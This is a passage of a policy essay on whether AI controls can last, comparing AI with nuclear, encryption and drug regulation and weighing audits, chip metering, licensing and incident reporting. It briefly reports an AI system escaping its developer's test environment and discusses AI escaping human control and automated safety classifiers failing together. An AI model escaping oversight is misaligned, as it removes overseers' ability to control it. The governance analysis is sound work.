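*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) arrives at a similar division for AI in a different way. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Four are reversible, including weak enforcement and too much influence for AI companies. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The weights of the best open models take up about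 one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a government could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Chemical weapons inspectors could at least watch states destroy their declared stockpiles.

These conclusions should be treated with caution because the cases were not chosen at random, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out what mattered. Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, and there are only six historical cases, so many other explanations would also fit. "Choke point" is also hard to define consistently. American software firms looked like one in 1985 but not in 1999, and if the term covers only inputs that stayed scarce, choke points will always appear to work. The cases aren't independent either, since the United States plays a leading part in all of them. Comparisons within a single case are better evidence. For example, the states with triplicate prescription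 forms resembled their neighbours in many ways but had a different rule when OxyContin arrived. These comparisons provide more evidence about incentives and timing than about choke points.

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the differences can be informative, since it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for the bomb would fail for AI. This reply supports using history to find the weak points in a proposal better than it supports using history to forecast. The 81 years with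 few nuclear states are weak evidence of how long AI controls will last unless the two technologies are alike in the ways that matter, and they clearly differ in one of those ways because AI models, unlike bombs, can be downloaded.

### How long international organisations last

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) offers a larger sample for one part of the question, whether institutions survive at all. It traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist.

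The organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, but this figure understates how long international organisations last because it leaves out every survivor. About 111 of the 561 organisations, or half of the 218 that died, ended within 20 years of founding, so roughly four in five outlived their first work generation. The true share is a little lower, since some of the youngest organisations had not yet reached 20 in 2015.

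These figures count against the idea that organisations become more fragile with age, though there are too few cases to show that age protects them. Losing a fifth of the organisations in 20 years means a death rate of about 1.1% a year. If that rate had been constant, no more than about 7 of the 24 organisations founded before 1900 would have survived to 2015, but 11 did.

War and political upheaval did much more damage. Eight organisations died in the 1910s, 19% of those in existence, compared with one in the decade before. Security organisations died more often than average, and governments tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific bodies lasted longer, as did organisations with worldwide membership. An international AI safety body would have technical staff but a security purpose, so it is unclear which death rate applies. The higher rate seems more likely if the United States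 and China treat AI mainly as a source of military power.

Survival is also a weak measure of whether an organisation works. Successors replaced 61 of the defunct organisations, but some had weaker powers, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did when it followed CoCom. An organisation that survives can also be unable to do its job, as when the IAEA cannot visit most of Iran's nuclear sites. For AI, diffusion is probably a tighter limit than institutional survival, because the technology could spread beyond a safety body's control long before the body's members considered closing it.

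### What happens as copying gets cheaper

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, models how falling costs can defeat a regime whose staff do everything right. Each actor, whether a state, a company or a criminal group, compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. The process then runs like this:

1. A leading developer demonstrates the capability. The cost of reproducing it starts to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.
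2. At each lower price, the capability becomes worthwhile for actors who would not have paid the old one.
3. The number who want it moves further above the number whom the regime is prepared to let have it, so enforcement takes more work.
4. The regime fails if that work outgrows what it can sustain.

Weinberg's multiplication applies here too, with the number of holders depending on the technology's price. Falling costs do not guarantee failure. Sytsma finds that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Sytsma recommends raising the price, for example through export controls or rules on cloud computing, and investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

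A worked example shows how much time this might buy. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce when it first appears, and the cost halves every *h* months. The time until it costs some lower amount is

*months = h × log₂(starting cost ÷ lower cost)*.

A fall from $1 billion to $1 million is a factor of 1,000, or almost exactly ten halvings. If the cost halves every 8 months, the fall takes about 80 months, or a little under seven years. But the halving time is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies that range to the whole cost.

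| Fall in cost per year | Halving time | Months to $100 million | Months to $10 million | Months to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 | 53 | 80 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The faster rows probably overstate how quickly development costs fall, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and those costs may fall more slowly than the need for computing power. But the estimates leave out falling chip prices, which would make costs fall faster.

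The same formula shows why Sytsma thinks access controls can only delay outsiders. A control that triples an outsider's costs delays every date in the top row by about 13 months and every date in the bottom row by about three. The delay happens once, and the cost then keeps falling as before.

Whether enforcement can keep up depends on how fast its cost grows with the number of actors. Suppose the price of the capability falls from $1 billion to $1 million over 80 months, and each halving doubles the number of actors who would pay it, from ten to about 10,000. An agency that can watch ten actors at the start, and whose budget grows by 20% a year, can watch about 34 by the end. If it finds a method, such as tracking chips as they leave the factory, where doubling the number of actors adds only 10% to the cost, its costs rise 2.6-fold while its budget rises 3.4-fold, so it keeps up.

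However, a smooth fall in price can't explain the lag that AISI measured. After five months, the capability in this example would still cost about $650 million at the 8-month halving time, and about $180 million at the fastest rate. Few criminals have that much to spend, but they can get such abilities within months because a company that can afford the training publishes the model, and the price for everyone else drops at once to the cost of running it. So the most important number may be how many developers are close to the frontier and willing to publish, since one is enough to cause this drop.

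### Containment, adaptation and monopoly

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of containment. *The Closing Window* proposes that states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rivals verify all this. The plan focuses on training because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

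The nuclear case partly supports the plan. Advanced chips are a choke point because very few factories make them, and Barnett notes that tracking new chips would be easier than finding those already sold. But the limit on training would have to keep falling, because better algorithms would make smaller runs dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcing such agreements, concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the task most likely to fail as the limit falls. Officials enforcing the limit would need to lower it, but would face the same pressure to raise it that American export officials faced in the 1990s.

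Barnett also expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research. Relatively few people can now advance the frontier, which would make such limits easier to apply. But cryptography was also a tiny field when the NSA began reviewing papers, and the most important papers were already public by then.

The politics of containing AI look worse than they did for the bomb. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue the nuclear treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons bring a government both stigma and prestige, while leadership in AI brings only prestige, so a government that holds back may look weak. These arguments suggest that containment would fail for abilities already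 in published models, but they don't rule out containing the largest training runs while chips are scarce, if Washington and Beijing both want to.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controls should only buy time. She separates two aims that people often confuse. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, even as those get more expensive, but to keep one fixed ability from terrorists it has to watch more and more people, because that ability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anyone's soil. She therefore treats the gap between leading and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for what attackers will soon be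 able to do.

For fixed abilities, this fits the record better than permanent containment does. But past institutions rarely adapted in anything like five months. The FAA ordered a new 737 rudder system 11 years after the first crash, and NNSA had seven years' warning about Fogbank. Software has sometimes been fixed faster. Most of the web servers that still accepted export-grade ciphers stopped within a week of the public alarm, though only after 15 years of exposure. So a short buffer might be enough to patch a known flaw in maintained software, but not to rebuild a power grid's controls or develop a vaccine. An article in Lawfare objects that a buffer doesn't come with a strategy for using it, and compares it to a lockdown with no vaccine on the way.

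Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and supports limited delays to lengthen it. Better forecasts would also lengthen it, because defenders could start preparing before the ability appeared. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that, by June 2026, they no longer thought they could keep powerful AI hacking tools in benign hands.

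In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few can make society less safe. If many applications rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the applications that use it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restriction also keeps outside researchers from studying the best systems, and distracts from defences that would still work after somebody leaked or stole a model. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society more resilient, partly by making AI widely available to defenders.

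Encryption is the best historical support for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Controls on it left ordinary users with weak products, and those weaknesses outlived the controls. Practice Fusion's opioid alert also shows how far the effects of a single corrupted system can spread. The triplicate forms are evidence against their argument, because the forms restricted access, probably saved many lives, and created no obvious new weakness. Their claim that finding software flaws tends to favour defenders is plausible for companies that patch quickly, but much less plausible for a small hospital with old equipment. That claim would not apply to a biological weapon, where they would rely on restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which is another choke point. They also concede that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

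Toner is closer to Barnett than to Narayanan and Kapoor on the danger of AI escaping human control. Toner's argument covers people misusing AI but explicitly excludes this danger, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which danger comes first. Containing large training runs does little about models that are already public if the first danger is hacking by criminals, but there may be no second chance to adapt if it is a system that nobody can control.

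A more radical proposal is to put the most advanced AI under a single holder. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, with an international body as that holder. Such a body might need less intrusive inspections than a treaty among rivals, because a large enough lead would discourage others from trying to catch up. They compare this with three other arrangements they consider potentially viable: a non-proliferation treaty with rules on use, close monitoring of development in every country, and dominance by whichever state or company gets far enough ahead. They think it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, monitoring or an international monopoly is the most feasible. They also find no clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology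 that had no ready substitute.

The history gives little support to the stronger claim that only a monopoly would last. The one serious attempt to create a monopoly failed within a year because neither side would take the early risk. A monopoly also needs a lead that grows, or at least holds, and the measured lead in AI is a few months. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that leaders may pull further ahead once AI speeds up research. That speedup could already be happening inside the laboratories, but there is no public evidence that it has left rivals unable to catch up. Even a successful monopoly would remove only the danger of having many holders. If the single holder became careless or abused its position, there would be no competitor to show that anything better was possible.

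### What is new about AI

Past gatekeepers usually had years to notice that a technology was changing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months in 2026, up from every eight months previously. If that continued, a rule that took two years to write would be six doublings out of date when it took effect. At that pace, the spread of the technology will probably make an AI control ineffective before staff turnover does, the reverse of what happened with the warhead crews.

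AI also weakens the protection that tacit knowledge provided with the bomb. Much of the skill is in the published model, so a person who runs it can get help with hacking without first learning to hack. AI research could lose this protection too. Barnett warns that restricting human researchers would achieve far less once AI could do their work.

The overseers may also be losing skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that prepared them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in 2025 at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% a few months afterwards. This was not a randomised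 trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

A small randomised trial suggests the same for people still learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a later quiz about the tools, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. Participants who asked the AI for explanations, not just code, tended to learn more.

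AI safety staff are exposed to this loss of skill because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Someone who reviews a model's work all day may get better at reviewing, at least for a while, by drawing on skills learned from doing the work by hand. A recruit who has never done it by hand lacks those skills. Younger bomb designers came to trust their computer programs completely during a testing halt of only three years. An AI laboratory might go through six model generations in that time.

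AI can also do some of the guarding, as Anthropic's classifiers already do. This could keep enforcement costs growing slowly, as Sytsma recommends, since a company can copy a classifier far more cheaply than it can train an inspector. Classifiers also don't get bored. Weinberg worried about boredom in reactor crews, and it was part of the trouble at Minot. Inspectors of a chip agreement could use AI to search satellite images and trade records for hidden data centres.

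Automated guards that are copies of one model make the same mistakes. If four copies each fail one time in 100, and always on the same cases, they all fail together one time in 100, whereas four independent checks would all fail together one time in 100 million. Using models from different companies would help, but less so if the companies trained them on similar data or distilled them from one another. People would still have to notice when the automated guards were wrong, which takes skills they lose by leaving the work to AI.

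## What has kept such regimes working

In 1995 Todd La Porte and Ann Keller, political scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how an institution could keep a promise for about seven work generations, or 140 years. They were thinking of nuclear materials and found almost no earlier research on the question.

About 1.1% of international organisations have ceased to exist each year. An institution with the same risk would have about a one in five chance of lasting seven work generations, or 140 years. For a nine in ten chance, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 1,300 a year.

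La Porte and Keller thought an institution needed both lasting will and lasting capacity. Will is more likely to last if the commitments are in writing, if respected figures uphold the norm of honouring them, and if outside watchdogs have the resources to notice lapses. Capacity depends on training successors, analysing how today's decisions will affect people later, and detecting and repairing failures early. The table compares these conditions with the historical cases.

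| Condition | Present where control held | Missing where control slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | The law that sets the naval reactor director's eight-year term | Rarely missing: the crews at Minot had written checks and skipped them |
| Norms upheld by respected figures | A four-star director of naval reactors | The senior full-time nuclear officer in the bomber and missile command fell from four-star general to colonel |
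| Outside watchdogs with resources | Independent crash investigators | An FAA office of 47 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 |
| Skills and training | Airline captains' simulator sessions every six months | Almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had left |
| Analysis of future effects | No clear example | Officials raised the limits on computer exports without the required studies |
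| Early detection and repair | Pilots' confidential reports | A decade of warnings before the Minot flight |

Written commitments are the least useful for telling successful regimes from failed ones, because nearly every regime had them. Outside watchdogs and early repair are more useful, but it is easy to find such conditions in a regime you already know succeeded. Detecting problems also does little good if nobody fixes them. The FAA, for example, had records of close encounters between aircraft near Reagan National Airport but did not use them.

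The conditions also cover only decay within the institution. The NSA kept its skill and commitment for 50 years, and strong encryption spread anyway. La Porte and Keller were writing about a hazard that stays where people put it, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its weights are public. So their conditions could keep an AI company or regulator committed to its job without keeping the technology under control.

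### Planning for failure

Five years later, an American panel was much less hopeful. The Department of Energy had 144 sites contaminated by nuclear work, and expected that 109 would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It planned to rely on fences, guards, records and limits on land use for as long as the hazard lasted. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) found "no convincing evidence" that such measures are reliable over the long term, and recommended that planners assume many of them would eventually fail.

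This finding is weaker than it may sound, because the oldest of these sites dated from the 1940s and none could have had a long record of success. The panel also allowed that people might guard a site for tens or even a few hundred years, a range that includes La Porte and Keller's 140, but doubted that anyone could do so for thousands.

The panel also noticed that nobody assessed the institutions guarding nuclear waste as rigorously as engineers assess a deep repository for it. The engineers must consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, which averages 1 in 100 million per year. The National Research Council wanted "institutional performance assessments", but said that the methods for them did not exist. Similarly, AI companies run detailed tests on their models, but there is no comparable test of whether a company's safety commitments would survive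 a new owner or a year of heavy losses.

*Planning for fallibility*, one of the panel's five principles, starts with an order of preference. It is best to remove the hazard. If that is impossible, it is better to isolate it physically than to rely on people to keep watching it. For AI, the order might look like this:

1. **Remove the dangerous ability.** In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered text about biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model stayed ignorant even after they trained it further on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. It could still use dangerous information that somebody put in front of it. Hacking seems harder to remove, to judge by Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
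2. **Isolate the model.** A developer can keep the weights on well-guarded servers.
3. **Watch how people use it.** Classifiers, vetting and bans belong here. They need constant attention, and they are what AI companies rely on most.

The panel also wanted several measures with the same purpose and several organisations with the same task, as backup. It wanted each generation to leave the next one able to correct its mistakes. The next generation can't recall a model's weights once they are published, so a developer should need better evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model on its own servers.

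To protect funding, the panel suggested trust funds, which are harder for a legislature to cut than an annual budget. Protected funding may still not be enough. Utilities paid into the US Nuclear Waste Fund from 1983 to 2014, and it holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent repository for their spent fuel because politicians have not agreed on a site. The panel also recommended paying citizens to look for lapses, but warned against depending on them, because citizen groups suffer "atrophy of vigilance" too.

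### Rules for AI companies

A regulator first has to decide who must follow the rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. That tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth. In the 1990s, American officials also had trouble keeping their limits on computer exports in line with growing computing power.

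Entity-based regulation applies to companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It notes that OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at programming, although it almost certainly used too little computing power to fall under a proposed California law. Company-wide rules could also cover things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how the company guards its secrets or uses models internally. Legislators would not have to revise the threshold so often, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

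That makes it a good fit for La Porte and Keller's conditions, which assume that a lasting body exists to keep the promise. But Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it may not be enough once models well behind the frontier are dangerous, and say they have no very good answer for that case. An American law would also have little power over Moonshot.

California combines the two approaches. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, puts the most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with colleagues on 23 July. Its requirements would grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).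 LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

**Licensing** would go further, because a company would need permission before it released a model. A Senate draft reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the election. For now, the federal government reviews models under a framework that it calls voluntary.

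The history supports licensing only if the licensing office's staff understand the technology well enough to know when to refuse a licence. The FAA had full legal power over the 737 MAX but did not understand MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. The experience with doctors suggests that licences should also expire, so that holders have to requalify. A new AI licensing office would need highly paid specialists from its first day, and would compete for them with the companies it licensed.

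### People who can report a problem

**Outside evaluators** test a company's models and check its safety claims. To be useful, they need access that the company cannot withdraw after a bad report, and funding that does not depend on pleasing it. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes how the Commerce Department would license and oversee independent verification organisations to examine the largest developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases. OpenAI also supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

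Who pays auditors may matter as much as whether the law requires audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which about half of the factories were randomly assigned an auditor. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. But it is unusually strong evidence that the same kind of auditor behaves differently under different incentives, and it would be cheap to copy for AI.

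**Protection for staff** matters because insiders have exposed many of the worst breaches. A trading company employee's letter revealed the Toshiba sale, a sailor reported the cheating at the naval reactor school, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which breached a treaty. But American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many AI risks involve nothing illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage.

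California's law protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if the risk breaks no other law. But late amendments narrowed who is covered, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who found a problem might not qualify. Congress had broader proposals before it in August. Protecting employees who report such risks places very little burden on the public and would make a silence like the one at Boeing less likely.

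**Incident reporting** lets companies learn from one another's accidents. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours, and the EU requires reports of serious incidents involving the largest models. The FRONTIER Act would add a national system and also require the biggest developers it covers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. That would help outsiders see how far the laboratories' internal models are ahead of public ones. The bill's sponsors introduced it the week news broke that an AI system had escaped from its developer's test environment. One of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Lori Trahan's office.

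Unlike aviation's confidential reporting system, the FRONTIER Act depends on penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue would notice but could afford. A fine may make a company report an escape it knows about, but it is less likely to make a junior researcher mention a near miss.

### Chips and international inspectors

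A government or treaty partner might also want to check what a company's chips are doing without relying on the company's word. One design would spread about 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. Each block would hold an allowance that ran down as the chip worked, and the chip would stop unless it received a new signed licence. If this worked, checking ten times as many chips would take few extra inspectors, which is the kind of enforcement favoured in the RAND model.

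Ansari assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that reveal large training runs. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it, but no one has systematically tested it against people who are. On-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones. At six months per model generation, that is 11 to 16 generations. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a simpler mechanism to confirm the location of exported AI chips.

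These devices can be breakable as long as they show when somebody has tampered with them. Ansari compares them to the seals used by nuclear inspectors. Developing them is worth funding now, even though the need is uncertain, because it will be too late to start once there is a treaty to verify.

An **international inspectorate** could use such tools to check what rival countries are doing. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security agreements and concluded that verification was essential. Their clearest contrast is between chemical and biological weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice, and the country has no right to refuse them. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors and failed to detect the Soviet programme. The United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance, partly to protect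 companies' secrets, and AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

But a strong legal power can go unused. No country requested one of these short-notice chemical inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Inspectors may also need outsiders to tell them where to look. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. No AI inspectorate exists yet. The closest body is a scientific panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, which can write reports but not carry out inspections.

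### Defences that work after a model is public

Once a dangerous ability is in an open-weight model, it may still be possible to control something else an attacker needs, such as DNA for a biological weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI could redesign toxins so that the screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a patch that caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work, and published only after it was in place.

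Screening DNA orders can stop someone who knows how to do harm from getting the material, much as a prescription requirement does, whichever AI model they used. The weak points are companies that don't screen and machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Most screening began voluntarily. American rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered them revised. The European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in December 2025. Hacking has no comparable material to control, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

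For hacking, the best use of the lag is therefore to repair software before everyone has the tool that can break it. Project Glasswing did this, but only because Anthropic chose to. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified, and that it would probably have to rely on frontier models. A government could decide in advance which hospitals, utilities and volunteer software projects get early access to new models and who pays for the repairs. Negotiating this could easily use up a five-month lag if talks began only when a new model appeared.

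This proposal depends less on lasting institutions than the others do. A repaired flaw stays repaired even if the programme later loses its funding, although new software brings new flaws.

### When the guardian becomes the danger

A lasting guardian is good only if it serves a good purpose, which everything above takes for granted. The people inside an institution may change its purpose while its skills and discipline stay intact. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, with the written mission, trained staff and respected leadership that La Porte and Keller recommend. He also kept files on politicians and had agents spy on Martin Luther King.

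Guardians can also use safety rules to keep out competitors. American doctors once campaigned to abolish midwives who were probably safer than the doctors themselves. The same motive could explain OpenAI's support for audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. That explanation is less convincing than it would be for a licence that every developer needed, because the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the biggest developers.

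Regulators who follow others' lead should worry more about abuse by governments, because the power to stop a dangerous model is also the power to punish a company. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A president could use that power against a company for political reasons. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. A law could reduce the danger by requiring the government to publish its reasons, courts to review orders quickly, and orders to expire automatically unless the government justifies them again.

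Rules that cannot be loosened also do harm, as the long restrictions on buprenorphine and encryption did. An AI rule written today will almost certainly restrict something that turns out to be harmless.

Term limits are one remedy. In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The limit prevents another tenure as long as Hoover's, but it doesn't stop presidents from dismissing directors before their terms end, as they did in 1993 and 2017. The head of an AI regulator would need both a maximum term and some protection against early dismissal. The naval reactor programme comes close to this arrangement. The chemical weapons inspectorate's experience suggests that such limits should not apply to ordinary staff.

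Another remedy is a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is about six model generations, so a review by then seems reasonable. Sunsets have sometimes forced such a review. In 2015, part of the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was about to expire, so Congress had to debate it, and ended the programme.

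Expiry dates can also backfire. The law behind American export controls on computers expired in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency. The expiry weakened Congress more than it weakened the controls. New START ran out with nothing to replace it. It would be safer to let emergency powers expire by default, but keep basic duties such as incident reporting in force and require legislators to review them.

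The remaining remedy is to let more people take part in the decisions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the communities most exposed to military AI binding vetoes over its transfer and use, because advice is easy to ignore. But the paper's mathematical model assumes that vetoes are fully enforced, so it can't show that they would be. The paper also cites the IAEA as an example of veto power, although the agency can only inspect and report.

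The effect of a veto depends on what it covers. CoCom's members could veto new controls as well as sales. A community's veto over one use of AI would be like a veto over a sale, and could prevent a specific harm. If every affected group could also veto changes to the rules, the regime could neither tighten when models improved nor loosen when a danger proved smaller than people had feared.
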